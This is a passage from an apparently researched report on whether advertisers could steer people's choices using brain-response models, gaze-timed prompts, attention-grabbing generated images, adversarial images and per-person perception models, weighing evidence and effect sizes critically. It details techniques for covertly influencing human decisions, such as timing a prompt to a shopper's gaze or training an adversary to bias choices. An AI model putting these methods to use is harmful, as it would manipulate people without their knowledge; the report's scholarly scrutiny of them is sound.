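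|---|---|---|---|
| Memento10k | Memento10k | 0.544 | 0.594 |
| VideoMem | VideoMem | 0.415 | 0.368 |
| Memento10k | VideoMem | 0.377 | 0.301 |
| VideoMem | Memento10k | 0.139 | 0.450 |

Before scoring the clips, Rodrigues wrote down the hypothesis that predicted brain activity would win on Memento10k. It lost there but won on VideoMem, and Rodrigues got the same results with all ten ways of dividing the clips. Simply compressing the video model's output did not reproduce the advantage on VideoMem, so translating a video into predicted brain activity does seem to add useful information in some cases. It is unclear which cases, because the clips in the two collections differ in length and content.

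An advertiser probably has better options. Rodrigues notes that recent systems combining visual and language features achieve correlations of about 0.67 to 0.74 on memorability, though not necessarily on the same clips.

### Missing maps of the senses

Designers also have to decide where to put things on a screen. In a real brain, the left side of the visual cortex responds to the right half of the view, and neighbouring parts of the view activate neighbouring parts of the cortex. In November 2026, Strawa looked for maps like this in TRIBE v2's predictions (*An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model*) by giving the model the flickering patterns, moving dots and tones that scientists use to map human brains. Strawa first checked that the analysis could distinguish an artificial model with built-in maps from one without them.

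TRIBE v2's predictions hardly depended on which side of the screen a pattern was on. The difference was 0.05 standard deviations, compared with 2.73 for the artificial model with maps. The predictions also lacked the map of pitch found in the auditory cortex. The frequency that produced the strongest predicted response varied by only 0.14 octaves between points, compared with 2 octaves in the artificial model. However, TRIBE v2 clearly succeeded with motion. Of the 1% of points that responded most strongly to moving dots, 22% were in a known motion area that makes up 0.42% of the cortex.

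Strawa had predicted the visual failure from the model's design. TRIBE v2 averages the video model's output across the whole frame before passing it to the transformer, and this averaging removes most information about position. Training the same design on more scans would probably not restore it. TRIBE v2 is therefore poorly suited to choosing which side of a page should hold a cancel button, whereas gaze models predict locations directly.

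The software may be more useful for comparing what pictures contain. *Can a Neural Encoding Model Replicate an fMRI Visualization Study?* (September 2026) used TRIBE v2 to simulate an earlier brain-scanning study of charts. The predictions reproduced the direction of most effects on the cortex, even though the charts were artificial still images and the model was trained on films, clips and stories. An advertiser choosing between two pictures would also need to know the size of an effect and whether it mattered to customers.

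### Simulating EEG

*Concept2Brain* (Santos-Mayo, Gilbert and colleagues, *Nature Communications*, 2026) describes a model of the same name that simulates EEG, which tracks faster changes in brain activity than fMRI does. The researchers trained it on recordings of 88 people looking at 360 photographs. An existing AI model called CLIP summarises a picture or written description as a list of numbers, which Concept2Brain converts into simulated EEG for any of 88 "virtual participants", each modelled on one of the people recorded.

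Simulated and real signals had a correlation of 0.64 across all participants, electrodes and moments. The correlation was also above 0.6 for most of the pictures left out of training. Some of this agreement probably reflects the sequence of waves that almost any picture evokes. Predicting how responses vary between pictures is harder. For 1,078 new pictures, the researchers simulated a late brain wave that tends to be larger for emotional images, and compared its size with people's ratings of how arousing the pictures were. The correlation was 0.23, so the size of the simulated wave accounted for about 5% of the variation in ratings.

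Concept2Brain comes closer than the released TRIBE v2 to modelling individuals. Each virtual participant's average signal resembled that of its own human counterpart more than anyone else's. But each person's EEG signal has a characteristic shape, and a model could pass this test by reproducing that shape, so the test does not show that the model can predict which picture will affect one person more than another person. Simulating a new customer would also require an EEG recording of that customer.

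In one demonstration, the researchers entered two statements about climate change. The simulated brains responded more strongly to the one that emphasised harmful consequences than to the one about ways of limiting them. The model was trained only on responses to pictures, and Santos-Mayo and colleagues advise particular caution with text. A stronger brain response also would not show that a statement had persuaded anyone, though someone writing a political advertisement might be tempted to use the model to compare statements.

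### What marketers promise

The Keyword notes that Meta has not presented TRIBE v2 as an advertising tool, but the marketing agency Digital Applied suggests that marketing teams could eventually use it to test ads and designs without scanning anyone. *Neurological Plausibility of AI-Generated Music for Commercial Environments* (2026) applies it to background music. The makers of an online tool called *TRIBE2* offer to "predict where your video loses the viewer". They combine predicted activity from five zones of the cortex into an "engagement signal", much as Sahu and Pandey did in the test that found no useful correlation with replays. The formulas differ, so the tool could still work, but its makers would need to show this with data on when people stop watching.

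Some promises require finer timing than the model can provide. Fakewhale's *The Gap Between the Promise of a “Digital Twin” of the Brain* describes social media posts that invite advertisers to find out whether the audience's brain will ignore a video "in 0.3 seconds". TRIBE v2 makes one prediction per second, and its actual precision is lower because blood flow responds slowly. The documentation for Brain Encoding Response Generator's *fmri-dascoli_2026-tribe_v2* warns against matching each second of predicted activity to the same second of the video. *TRIBE2* tells users to treat its timestamps as approximate.

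Other tools attach psychological labels to predicted activity. *Ad Brain Scorer* converts activity in language regions, including Broca's area, into a score for "message clarity and persuasiveness". This is the reverse inference that Cao and Reimann warned about. In the simulations by d'Ascoli and colleagues, complex sentences evoked more activity in Broca's area than simple ones, so an ad with complex sentences might get a higher score for clarity.

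Software can also search for content that produces extreme predictions. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026), a program adjusted images to increase predicted activity in a region that responds to faces. The best image scored 0.343, compared with 0.080 for a photograph of a real face. The paper measured only predicted activity, and it compares such images to adversarial examples, which are inputs that exploit quirks of a model. If human brains responded as predicted, an advertiser might be able to design pictures that held people's attention more strongly than anything they normally see. Researchers would have to show the images to people in a scanner to test whether brains respond this way, and they would need a further experiment to learn whether the images changed what people looked at or bought.

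Meta's licence for TRIBE v2 allows only non-commercial use, so a seller who used it to choose ads would probably violate the licence. The licence does not restrict Meta, which makes most of its money from advertising. It also does not prevent other companies from training similar models. D'Ascoli and colleagues needed 24 hours on 128 graphics processors to prepare the data, and another 24 hours on a single processor to train the model. Much of the brain data is publicly available, although some of it may have its own restrictions.

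## Experiments on whether steering the gaze changes choices

People tend to choose whatever they have looked at longest. Looking at a coat may make shoppers want it more, or they may look longest at the coat they already want. A seller can change what shoppers buy by steering their gaze only if looking itself affects their choice. Psychologists have tested whether it does by controlling how long people see each option and when they have to decide.

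### A model of how looking affects choosing

Krajbich, Armel and Rangel (2010), in *Visual fixations and the computation and comparison of value in simple choice*, developed what researchers now call the attentional drift-diffusion model. It treats a choice between two snacks as a running score that starts at 0. If the score reaches +1, the person takes the left snack, and if it reaches −1, she takes the right one. Each millisecond the score moves slightly, partly at random and partly in a direction that depends on where she is looking. While she looks at the left snack, the average change per millisecond is

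*d*(*L* − *θR*),

and while she looks at the right snack it is

−*d*(*R* − *θL*).

Here *L* and *R* are how much she likes the left and right snacks, and *d* sets how fast evidence builds up. The weight *θ*, between 0 and 1, reduces the value of the snack she is not looking at. If *θ* is 1, where she looks makes no difference, and if it is 0, she ignores a snack while she isn't looking at it.

If she spends a share *p* of her looking time on the left snack, the average drift of the score is

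*v* = *d*[*p*(*L* − *θR*) − (1 − *p*)(*R* − *θL*)],

and her chance of choosing the left snack is about

1 / (1 + exp(−2*v*/*σ*²)),

where *σ*² is the variance of the random movement in each millisecond. This formula is an approximation, because it blends her looks into a steady average, whereas real people switch back and forth.

The values that best fitted the experiment by Krajbich and colleagues were *d* = 0.0002, *θ* = 0.3 and *σ* = 0.02. Suppose she rates the left snack 3 and the right snack 4. If she divides her looking time equally, the drift is 0.0002 × (0.5 × 1.8 − 0.5 × 3.1), or −0.00013, and she has about a 34% chance of choosing the left snack, which she likes less. If a bright label raises the left snack's share of her looking time to 60%, the drift shrinks to −0.000032 and the chance rises to about 46%.

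This increase depends heavily on *θ*. Krajbich and colleagues estimated *θ* at 0.3 by pooling everybody's choices, but the average was 0.52 when they fitted the model to each person separately. With *θ* at 0.52 and the other values unchanged, the same shift in gaze raises the chance from about 32% to 40%. Individual estimates varied widely. For 4 of the 39 people, *θ* was 1 or higher, so the model does not predict that a bright label would sway them. A seller who knew each customer's *θ* would therefore know whose gaze was worth steering, though nobody seems to have tried this.

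The 39 Caltech students rated 70 snacks and then made 100 choices between pairs while a camera recorded their gaze. Afterwards, each student had to eat the snack they had chosen in one randomly selected pair. The researchers fitted the model to half of the choices and tested it on the other half. It reproduced how often the students chose the snack they had rated higher (78% of the time), how long they took to decide, and their tendency to choose whichever snack they looked at last. Students who more often looked left first also chose the left snack more often.

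### Whether gaze leads preference or follows it

The bright-label example assumes that the shopper's gaze affects the running score and not the reverse. If the score directed her gaze instead, drawing her eyes to the left snack might not change her choice.

Some of the students' behaviour supports the assumption. Apart from the first and last fixations of each choice, they looked at snacks they loved for about as long as at snacks they felt neutral about. Krajbich and colleagues also simulated a rival model in which a growing preference lengthens each look but looking does not affect preference. This model could reproduce the link between looking time and choice only if the simulated people looked back and forth far more often than the students did. The researchers call this comparison exploratory and say their data alone cannot establish that gaze affects choice. *Overt visual attention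 modulates decision-related signals in the frontal cortex* later reported brain scans showing that gaze amplified signals of accumulated value, but scans of people who look freely also cannot establish the direction of cause.

There is also a good reason for gaze to follow preference to some extent. Callaway, Rangel and Griffiths (2021), in *Fixation patterns in simple choice reflect optimal information sampling*, calculated where a person should look to make a good choice without wasting time. The best policy is to look at options that seem good but whose value is still uncertain, because studying a snack you will probably reject is of little use. People's gaze fit this policy reasonably well, but gaze can still affect preference even when it follows it.

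Also, looking at something may not make it more attractive in general. In the experiments in *Visual attention modulates the integration of goal-relevant evidence and not value*, people were sometimes asked to choose the item they liked more and sometimes the item they liked less. The paper concludes that attention strengthens whatever evidence matters for the current goal. If a coat holds a shopper's gaze, she might then be more likely to choose it when she is looking for a coat to buy, but more likely to remove it when she is deciding what to take out of an overfull basket.

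### Controlling how long people see each option

Shimojo, Simion and colleagues (2003), in *Gaze bias both reflects and influences preference*, asked people which of two faces was more attractive. People looked at both faces equally at first, then gradually looked more at the one they went on to choose. The researchers suspected a feedback loop, in which people look more at what they like and looking makes them like it more. According to Caltech, the same pattern appeared when people had to pick the less attractive face, which fits the idea that people direct their gaze according to their goal.

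To test whether shifting the gaze changes preference, the researchers showed the faces one at a time on opposite sides of the screen, one for 900 milliseconds and the other for 300, so that people had to keep moving their eyes between them. *Eye Movements in Risky Choice* puts the shift in preference at about 10% towards the face shown for longer. Preferences did not shift when the faces alternated in the centre of the screen, so that people saw one for longer without moving their eyes. The drift-diffusion model does not easily explain this difference, because people looked at one face for longer in both versions.

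*Biasing simple choices by manipulating relative visual attention* (Armel, Beaumel and Rangel, 2008) reports three experiments that used a similar method with foods and other items. When people had to look at an item for longer, they were 6 to 11% more likely to choose it if they liked it and 7% less likely if they disliked it. The model predicts this reversal. If a shopper rates two snacks −3 each and spends 60% of her looking time on the left one, her predicted chance of choosing it falls from 50% to about 40%. Drawing attention to a product could therefore reduce its sales among people who dislike it.

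But the model seems to overestimate how much steering achieves. In the face experiment, one face had three quarters of the viewing time. If a shopper divided her viewing time the same way between two snacks she rates 3, the fitted model predicts that she would choose the one she looks at longer about 74% of the time. The comparison is rough, because the fitted values come from decisions about food and the viewers of the faces did not control how long they looked. Still, a shift of about 10% suggests that much of the usual link between looking and choosing comes from people looking at what they already prefer.

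### Choosing the moment of decision

A seller can rarely control how long a shopper looks at each product. In *Biasing moral decisions by exploiting the dynamics of eye gaze*, Pärnamets, Johansson and colleagues (2015) let people look wherever they liked and controlled only when they had to answer. Volunteers heard a statement such as "Murder is sometimes justifiable" and saw two answers, "sometimes justifiable" and "never justifiable". Before each question, the software secretly picked one answer at random as the target. Once a volunteer had looked at the target for at least 750 milliseconds in total and at the other answer for at least 250, both answers vanished and the volunteer had to choose. If three seconds passed before that happened, the volunteer also had to choose.

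Because the target was random, volunteers would have picked it half the time if the timing had no effect. They picked it 58.2% of the time in one experiment and 55.4% in another. In interviews afterwards, none of them reported noticing any connection between their gaze and the prompt.

This is close to a pure case of hidden influence as Susser and colleagues define it. The volunteers could read both answers, and nobody gave them a false or misleading argument, but they did not know that the timing favoured one side. The software also took no account of reasons for or against the target answer, which is the carelessness that Klenk describes. The volunteers did deliberate, but the software cut their deliberation short at a moment that favoured the target answer.

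*Decision-Making in the Human-Machine Interface* compares the method to a scene in a restaurant. A woman who has decided to give up veal is looking back and forth between the veal and the chicken on the menu. The waiter happens to ask for her order when her eyes are on the veal, and she orders it. No one has manipulated her, because the waiter came by chance. A tablet menu with an eye camera could detect when she is looking at the veal and prompt her to order then. Pärnamets and colleagues themselves suggest that wearable devices could monitor shoppers' gaze "to carefully time interventions on consumers".

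In 2018, Ben Newell and Mike Le Pelley repeated the experiment and found that the timing biased some perceptual judgements but not moral ones. They also identified a problem with the original study, which Falandays and Spivey (2020) explain in *Biasing Moral Decisions Using Eye Movements*. Pärnamets and colleagues had excluded trials that reached the three-second limit. A volunteer with a firm opinion may never look at the opposing answer for as long as 750 milliseconds, so excluding these trials removes many of the cases in which the volunteer was going to reject the target.

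Suppose the timing has no effect and a volunteer answers 100 questions on which she has firm opinions. The target is her preferred answer on 50 of them, and she looks at it long enough to trigger the prompt all 50 times. On the other 50 she dislikes the target, and she triggers the prompt only 30 times. If the researchers count only the 80 trials with a triggered prompt, she appears to choose the target 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% if they count every trial.

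Pärnamets and colleagues had reported both figures, and their effect shrank but did not disappear. Falandays and Spivey thought Newell and Le Pelley might have found no effect because they took their questions from a study of a different population, and Newell and Le Pelley's volunteers may have had firmer opinions. Falandays and Spivey therefore chose 36 moral questions on which people in a pilot survey had split almost evenly, and tested 56 students. The table compares the results with and without the trials that timed out.

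| Experiment | People | Chose target, time-outs left out | Chose target, all trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pärnamets and colleagues, prompt only | 20 | 58.2% | 53.8% |
| Pärnamets and colleagues, early answers allowed | 21 | 55.4% | 53.3% |
| Falandays and Spivey, moral questions | 56 | 62.7% | 52.3% |
| Falandays and Spivey, yes-or-no questions | 56 | 65.7% | 49.0% |

In the last row, leaving out the time-outs creates an apparent bias of nearly 16 points, which disappears when they are included. For the moral questions, an effect of 2.3 points remained. It was statistically significant in a simple test, but not in an analysis that allowed for differences between people and between questions.

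Falandays and Spivey also simulated the experiment with a version of the drift-diffusion model. Across all trials, the simulated people chose the target 57.8% of the time on evenly balanced questions and 55.5% of the time when one answer was much more attractive. The model again predicted more influence than real people showed, including on the yes-or-no questions, where the students showed none. Some mismatch is to be expected because the researchers did not adjust the model to fit their data.

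### A more careful test with gambles

The best evidence that timing matters comes from Le Pelley and Newell, who had doubted it. Their November 2026 paper, *Exploiting the dynamics of gaze to modulate the evaluation of risky prospects*, reports two experiments with 217 students, who could win money. On each trial, a student chose between a guaranteed number of points and a gamble with a 50% chance of a larger number. After each choice, the software made the chosen option slightly worse and the other slightly better, until the student was close to indifferent between them. In one condition, the software aimed to interrupt students while they were looking at the guaranteed points, and in the other while they were looking at the gamble. Le Pelley and Newell kept the trials that timed out.

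On average, students valued 100 certain points the same as a 50% chance of 283 points when the timing favoured the safe option, and the same as a 50% chance of 266 when it favoured the gamble. This 17-point difference, about 6% of the prize, appeared in both experiments, although in the first it became clear only towards the end, when students valued the two options almost equally.

The students took in both options. The displays contained only two numbers and a shaded ring, and on separate trials where one option was clearly better, students chose it at least 95% of the time. Interrupting someone can also change her choice by keeping information from her. Le Pelley and Newell suspect that this happened in an earlier experiment with complicated tables of odds, where people may have favoured an option because it was the only one they had had time to take in. Giving people more information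 can also change their choices. Civai, Capraro and Polonio found that people changed their response to an injustice done to somebody else after exposure to information such as how the victim had fared. The students in the gambling experiments, by contrast, had all the relevant facts however the software timed the prompt.

However, the results do not fit the formula with *p*. Students spent only about 45% of their looking time on the favoured option, so the formula would predict a slight bias against it. The software had instead changed the last look, which fell on the favoured option in 88% of trials. Le Pelley and Newell suggest that people may have kept gathering evidence for that option after it vanished from the screen. They could not check this because they stopped recording gaze when the options disappeared.

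### How large the effect is

*A Meta-Analysis on the Effect of Visual Attention on Choice* (Bhatnagar and Orquin, 2022) combined experiments that manipulated attention while people chose between two options. When researchers controlled how long people saw each option, people chose the one they saw longer 54.1% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When researchers controlled which option people looked at last, people chose that option 53.2% of the time. Controlling the first look had no reliable effect (50.7%). There were signs of a small publication bias, which would make the true effects slightly smaller.

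One of the easiest uses of a saliency map is to put a product where most people look first, but on average this has little effect on what they choose unless the product also holds their gaze or gets the last look. In a 2020 version of the analysis, Bhatnagar and Orquin pooled 18 articles, put the overall figure at 53.3%, and told marketers that they could use the effect by "triggering choices at critical moments during the search and decision process".

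Ghaffari and Fiedler (2018), in *The power of attention*, tried to measure how much of the link between gaze and choice comes from gaze influencing choice. They first interrupted 116 people much as Pärnamets and colleagues had, but concluded that selection effects made the result hard to interpret. They then showed another 100 people the options one at a time, in sequences copied from the gaze of people who had chosen freely, so that the new participants followed a typical pattern of looking that their own preferences had not produced. Steered attention changed 1.19% of choices overall. It explained at most 11.3% of the link between attention and choice, and people's own preferences explained the rest.

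If laboratory results carried over to a shop's website, a seller with a million customers, each choosing once between options they value about equally, could change between 12,000 and 41,000 of those choices. This could be profitable, but almost every customer's choice would stay the same. The effect would probably be smaller for customers with a clear favourite, since a slight push rarely outweighs a large difference in value.

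None of these experiments tested whether modelling individuals makes steering more effective. Controlling exposure requires no knowledge of the viewer. The software that timed the prompts responded to each person's eyes, but it applied the same rule to everyone and made no predictions. A seller with a good individual model might find better moments to interrupt, for example by learning how long a particular customer looks at a product before she turns back to its rival. To test this, researchers would have to compare such a model with the fixed rule.

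### Steering choices with a learned model

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, used a predictive model to steer people, based on their past choices and rewards rather than their gaze. They trained a neural network on people's decisions in a simple game until it could imitate a player. They then trained a second program, the adversary, to influence the imitation player, and tested the adversary on real people.

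In the game, people repeatedly chose between two squares, either of which might pay a reward. Before each choice, the adversary set whether each square would pay. It had to make the two squares pay equally often over the whole game, but people still chose its target square about 70% of the time. An adversary can do this by letting the other square pay mostly on turns when the player is unlikely to choose it, so that she misses most of those rewards. In a second game, people had to press a key for one symbol and hold back for another. The adversary reordered the symbols, which increased people's mistakes by nearly a quarter.

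A bias of 20 points is much larger than any effect in the gaze experiments, but the adversary had much more control. It decided what people experienced over many turns of a game about which they had no earlier preferences. People choosing between familiar products, such as coats, would be harder to influence this way. The imitation player was a population model built from other people's games, although it took account of what the current player had just done. The experiment therefore suggests that recent behaviour can be enough to steer someone effectively without a stored profile.

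The players may have been choosing rationally. Someone who sees one square give rewards more often has good reason to choose it, and the adversary took advantage of that by controlling which rewards the players saw.

### Images made to draw the eye

Advertisers can also steer gaze by changing the picture itself. *The Visual Environment and Attention in Decision Making* (2021) combined 122 measurements from eye-tracking studies and concluded that visual features such as salience, position and size guide attention at least as much as people's preferences and other cognitive factors do. Designers have long used colour and contrast to do this, and image generators can now produce a whole scene in which one object stands out.

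*Amplify What You Gaze At* (Dang, Yu and colleagues, September 2026) describes GazeME, a method for generating images that draw attention to a chosen object. A user describes a scene, such as an energy drink beside a mug of coffee, and names the object to emphasise. To train the method, the researchers generated 1,637 pictures and used a saliency model to score how strongly each object should draw the eye. They then taught an existing image generator two kinds of marker, one for objects to emphasise and one for objects to play down. GazeME puts the first kind around the chosen object in the user's description and the second kind around everything else.

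The researchers tested GazeME on 432 descriptions for which the ordinary generator tended to make the chosen object inconspicuous. Their score is a version of normalized scanpath saliency that averages over the object instead of over fixations. GazeME raised the score from 0.179 to 0.276. Asking the generator to emphasise the object raised it to 0.234, so anyone could get more than half of the improvement by prompting alone.

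These scores are predictions from the same saliency model that scored the training pictures, so GazeME may partly have learned to fit that model's quirks. Some evidence against this comes from 26 people who compared 17 pairs of pictures, each with one from GazeME and one from a method that edits a finished picture. GazeME's pictures received 68.8% of the votes for making the intended object stand out. But Dang and colleagues did not record where anyone looked or test whether the pictures changed what anyone chose. GazeME shows that software can use a model of where people generally look to generate pictures, but its effect on buyers is unknown.

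Earlier experiments with food suggest that drawing the eye to an option could change choices. In *Relative Visual Saliency Differences Induce Sizable Bias in Consumer Choice*, Mormann, Navalpakkam and colleagues varied how visually striking the options were in three experiments with real food choices. When people had to decide very quickly, visual saliency affected their choices more than their preferences did. The bias grew when people were distracted and was especially strong when they had no clear favourite. A striking picture might therefore work best on a hurried or distracted shopper, and smart glasses can already estimate mental load with moderate accuracy. However, these experiments did not combine striking pictures with such estimates, and a shopper who can take a minute to compare coats is in a very different position from someone who has to pick a snack at a glance.

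### Messages too brief to notice

Subliminal priming is the best-known proposal for influencing people through perception. It involves showing a word or picture too briefly for the viewer to notice, in the hope that it will still affect what she does. In 1957 the market researcher James Vicary announced that hidden messages in a cinema had increased sales of popcorn and Coca-Cola, but he later admitted that he had too little data to support the claim.

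Laboratory evidence is better than Vicary's but still limited. In *Beyond Vicary's fantasies*, Karremans, Stroebe and Claus (2006) flashed the name of an iced tea brand too briefly for people to notice. This made thirsty people more likely to choose that brand but had little effect on others. Later attempts to produce such effects have had mixed results. Researchers also cannot easily be sure that a message was subliminal, because the experiments by Nartker and colleagues cast doubt on people's reports that they noticed nothing.

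A seller with an eye-tracking camera would have little need for subliminal messages. In the gaze-timing experiments, people could see everything on the screen while it was there, but they didn't notice that the timing of its disappearance depended on their gaze. A ban on messages too brief to perceive would not cover that kind of influence.

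## Experiments that change what people see

Vision scientists have tested whether small, calculated changes to an image can change what people see in it. Experiments that steer the gaze, by contrast, influence which option a person looks at, or when she has to answer, without changing the options. A seller might alter a picture so that a shopper sees something different in it. One group has tried to make two particular people see the same image differently.

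### Why changes computed on a network can affect people

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible label, such as "dog" or "cat". Changing one pixel slightly changes these probabilities slightly, and software can calculate which change to each pixel would make "cat" more likely. By making thousands of small changes at once, it can turn a confident "dog" into a confident "cat" while people still see a dog. Researchers call the result an adversarial image. In symbols, the software searches for an altered image *x′* that minimises

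−log *p*(target | *x′*), with |*x′*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ| ≤ *ε* for every pixel value *i*.

Here *x* is the original image, *p* is the probability the network assigns to the target label, and *ε* is the most that any pixel value may change on a scale from 0 to 255.

Nobody can run this calculation on a person's brain. But images that fool one network often fool others with different designs, which suggests that the changes contain some real information about the target. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) therefore computed changes that fooled ten networks at once, hoping the changes would also affect people. They added a layer to the networks that blurs the outer parts of a picture, as the eye does.

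Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, argue that people and networks respond to the same changes because both have learned subtle statistical patterns in natural images. Similar wiring is a less likely explanation. They tested two kinds of network, only one of which is based on the visual cortex, and both produced changes that influenced people. In direct comparisons, the network that resembles the cortex less influenced people more, perhaps because its changes followed the edges of objects more closely.

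### Brief glimpses and longer looks

Elsayed and colleagues showed 38 people pictures for 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by random patterns to interrupt processing. People then chose between two labels, such as cat and dog. They made more mistakes on pictures whose pixel values had been changed by up to 32 levels than on the originals. To check that the changes had not simply made the pictures harder to see, the researchers also added the same changes upside down, which hardly affects networks. People made fewer mistakes with the upside-down changes than with the upright ones. Veerabadran and colleagues report what appears to be the same experiment, and put the difference at 4 to 9 percentage points.

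In another test, people had to choose between two wrong labels, such as cat and dog for a picture of an aeroplane that the software had altered towards "dog". They chose the label the software had targeted more than half the time, so the changes influenced which mistake they made. But the bias was statistically significant only when people answered quickly, and people with unlimited time generally recognised the altered pictures correctly.

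Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit and showed people two altered versions of one picture side by side. For example, people might see an omelette altered towards "cat" beside the same omelette altered towards "truck", and have to say which looked more like a cat. When the changes were at most 2 levels, people chose the version altered towards the target 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure was 85.3% for a network that the researchers had not used to make the images. The bias in people grew with larger changes, of up to 16 levels, and averaged about 6 percentage points.

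The question about the omelettes has no right answer, so a faint influence could change the choice. When people classified single pictures, they made few mistakes even with changes of 16 levels. People are therefore sensitive to changes that they might dismiss as noise, but these changes do not make an omelette look like a cat.

The results of such experiments depend heavily on the question and the available answers. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that people seldom agreed with networks about other kinds of adversarial image once the experimenters controlled for details such as which labels were available. Some of the earlier agreement seemed to come from educated guesses based on features such as colour. Veerabadran and colleagues partly answer this objection, because people chose differently between the same two pictures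 depending on which label the question named. Outside experiments, though, people rarely have to choose which of two similar pictures looks more like an unrelated object.

### Larger changes from robust networks

Developers can make a network robust by training it on adversarial images with their correct labels, so that small changes fool it less easily. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, found that the changes that do fool robust networks also have strong effects on people. They measured the size of a change as a distance,

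√(Σ(*x′*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ)²),

where each of an image's 150,528 values lies between 0 and 1. The greatest possible distance is 388, and two ordinary photographs are typically about 130 apart. Most of the results concern a limit of 30. Spread evenly over the image, a change of that size would move each value by about 8% of its range, or 20 of the 255 levels.

People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine animal categories. When the researchers tried only to disrupt recognition, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original animal. When they tried to make people see a particular animal, people chose it about 60% of the time. Changes computed on ordinary networks had almost no effect. Blending in a real photograph of the target animal within the same limit also had almost no effect. Disruption was about equally strong at viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds.

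| Experiment | Viewing time | Size of change | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsayed and colleagues | 63–71 ms | Up to 32 levels | 4 to 9 points more errors than with upside-down changes |
| Veerabadran and colleagues | Unlimited | Up to 2 levels | Chose the targeted version 52% of the time (chance 50%) |
| Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo | 200 ms | Distance of 30, equivalent to about 20 levels everywhere | Chose the target animal 60% of the time (chance 11%) |

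The strongest effect came from changes that people could probably see. If the software adds faint feathers and a beak to a picture of a dog, someone who answers "bird" may be describing the new picture fairly well. An advertiser who wants people to see a bird can simply show them one. It would be more worrying if someone could alter an impression without anyone noticing. Elsayed and colleagues and Veerabadran and colleagues both suggest that someone might make a politician's face look more trustworthy, but neither group tested this.

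Robust networks also predict what people see imperfectly. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, generated 1,008 images to which two robust networks assigned different labels with high confidence, and asked 60 people which of the two labels fitted. The networks used to make the images matched people's choices 49 to 51% of the time, no better than guessing, while the majority answer of other people matched them 85 to 87% of the time. Seventeen other robust networks matched a given person's choices 67% of the time on average, whereas two people agreed with each other 81% of the time. Reznik and colleagues designed the images to expose such failures, so networks would do better on ordinary photographs.

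### Images that two people read differently

These experiments made the same changes for everybody. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering and Manipulating Human Perceptual Variability*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to make two particular people see the same image differently. They used handwritten digits, because a badly written digit can look like a 3 to one person and a 5 to another. (This study is separate from the chatbot experiment by Wei, Qu and colleagues.)

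They began by looking for images near a network's decision boundary, where it is undecided between two labels, on the theory that such images would also divide people. To make them, they used a diffusion model, which starts with random noise and removes it step by step until a picture appears. At each step, the software adjusted the picture to reduce a number called the loss, which measures how far the picture is from what the researchers want. One version of the method used a single network and aimed for equal probabilities of, say, 3 and 7. Another aimed to make two networks disagree, using the loss

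*L* = *H*(*p*₁(*y*|*x*), *q*₁(*y*)) + *H*(*p*₂(*y*|*x*), *q*₂(*y*)).

Here *x* is the image and *y* is a digit. The networks' probabilities for each digit are *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the probabilities the researchers want are *q*₁ and *q*₂. The function *H*, called cross-entropy, is a penalty that grows as a network's probabilities move away from the desired ones. If the researchers want the first network to be certain of a 3 and the second to be certain of a 7, the loss becomes

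*L* = −log *p*₁(3|*x*) − log *p*₂(7|*x*).

If the first network gives an image a 90% chance of being a 3 and the second gives it a 90% chance of being a 7, the loss is about 0.2. For a clear 3, which the second network gives only a 5% chance of being a 7, the loss is about 3.1. Reducing the loss therefore moves the software from clear digits towards ones that the networks classify differently. The researchers also penalised images that people would be unlikely to accept as digits.

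Online volunteers then said which digit they saw in each image, with no time limit. The researchers excluded 154 of the 400 volunteers for failing checks with easy digits, which left 116,715 answers from 246 people about 19,943 images. They trained the networks on all of these answers to produce a group model, which was about 20 percentage points more accurate on these images than the original networks. To fit a model to one person, they trained the group model further on examples, half of which came from that person's answers.

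Fitting a model to each person added about 5 points of accuracy over the group model, and it helped for 241 of the 246 people. The gain was greatest for images that divided people most, and on ordinary handwritten digits the individual models were no better than the group model. In a version with pictures of animals, the gain was about 2 points. Some of the gain may come from knowing what type of viewer someone is. The researchers sorted people into eight clusters, and a model fitted to one person predicted others in the same cluster better than people outside it.

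To test whether the models could steer people, the researchers brought 18 people into the laboratory. Each person first identified about 500 ambiguous digits, and the researchers fitted a model to each person's answers. They then replaced the two networks in the loss with two people's models. For a hypothetical pair, Ana and Ben, the software would search for an image that Ana's model classified as a 3 and Ben's as a 7. The researchers made about 180 such images for each of 18 pairs and showed them to both people in the pair.

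The success rate is the share of images for which the two people chose different target digits. An image counts as a success even if Ana sees the 7 and Ben sees the 3, the reverse of what was intended. The targeted ratio is the share of these successes that went the intended way, with Ana seeing the 3 and Ben the 7. Compared with the images from the first round, the success rate rose by about 3 percentage points and the targeted ratio by about 12.

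The 12-point increase applies only to images that split the pair. Suppose that 20 of every 100 first-round images split Ana and Ben, 10 of them in the intended direction. If the success rate then rises from 20% to 23% and the targeted ratio from 50% to 62%, about 14 images in 100 will work as intended, compared with 10 before.

The first-round images came from networks that the researchers had not yet fitted to anyone. The researchers did not test images made with a group model, so the 3-point rise may partly reflect better knowledge of people in general. The 12-point rise is stronger evidence that the models had learned something about individuals, because a group model makes the same prediction for Ana and Ben and so cannot predict which of them will see the 3. However, the models may have learned habits of answering instead of differences in perception. If Ben tends to press 7 when unsure,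 a model could use this habit without capturing how the digits look to him.

The experiment also differs greatly from advertising. The researchers designed the digits to be ambiguous, people had to choose one of ten answers, and fitting each model took hundreds of trials. Nobody measured whether the images changed what people believed or bought. If a shop used a price tag that one customer read as $3 and another as $7, customers would discover the difference when they paid. In the paper's title, "manipulating" perception means changing people's answers in an experiment. Noggle's account of manipulation requires the manipulator to be trying to induce a mistake. An ambiguous digit has no correct reading, so on that account it would be hard to say that anyone had manipulated Ana or Ben.

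### Other models of one person's perception

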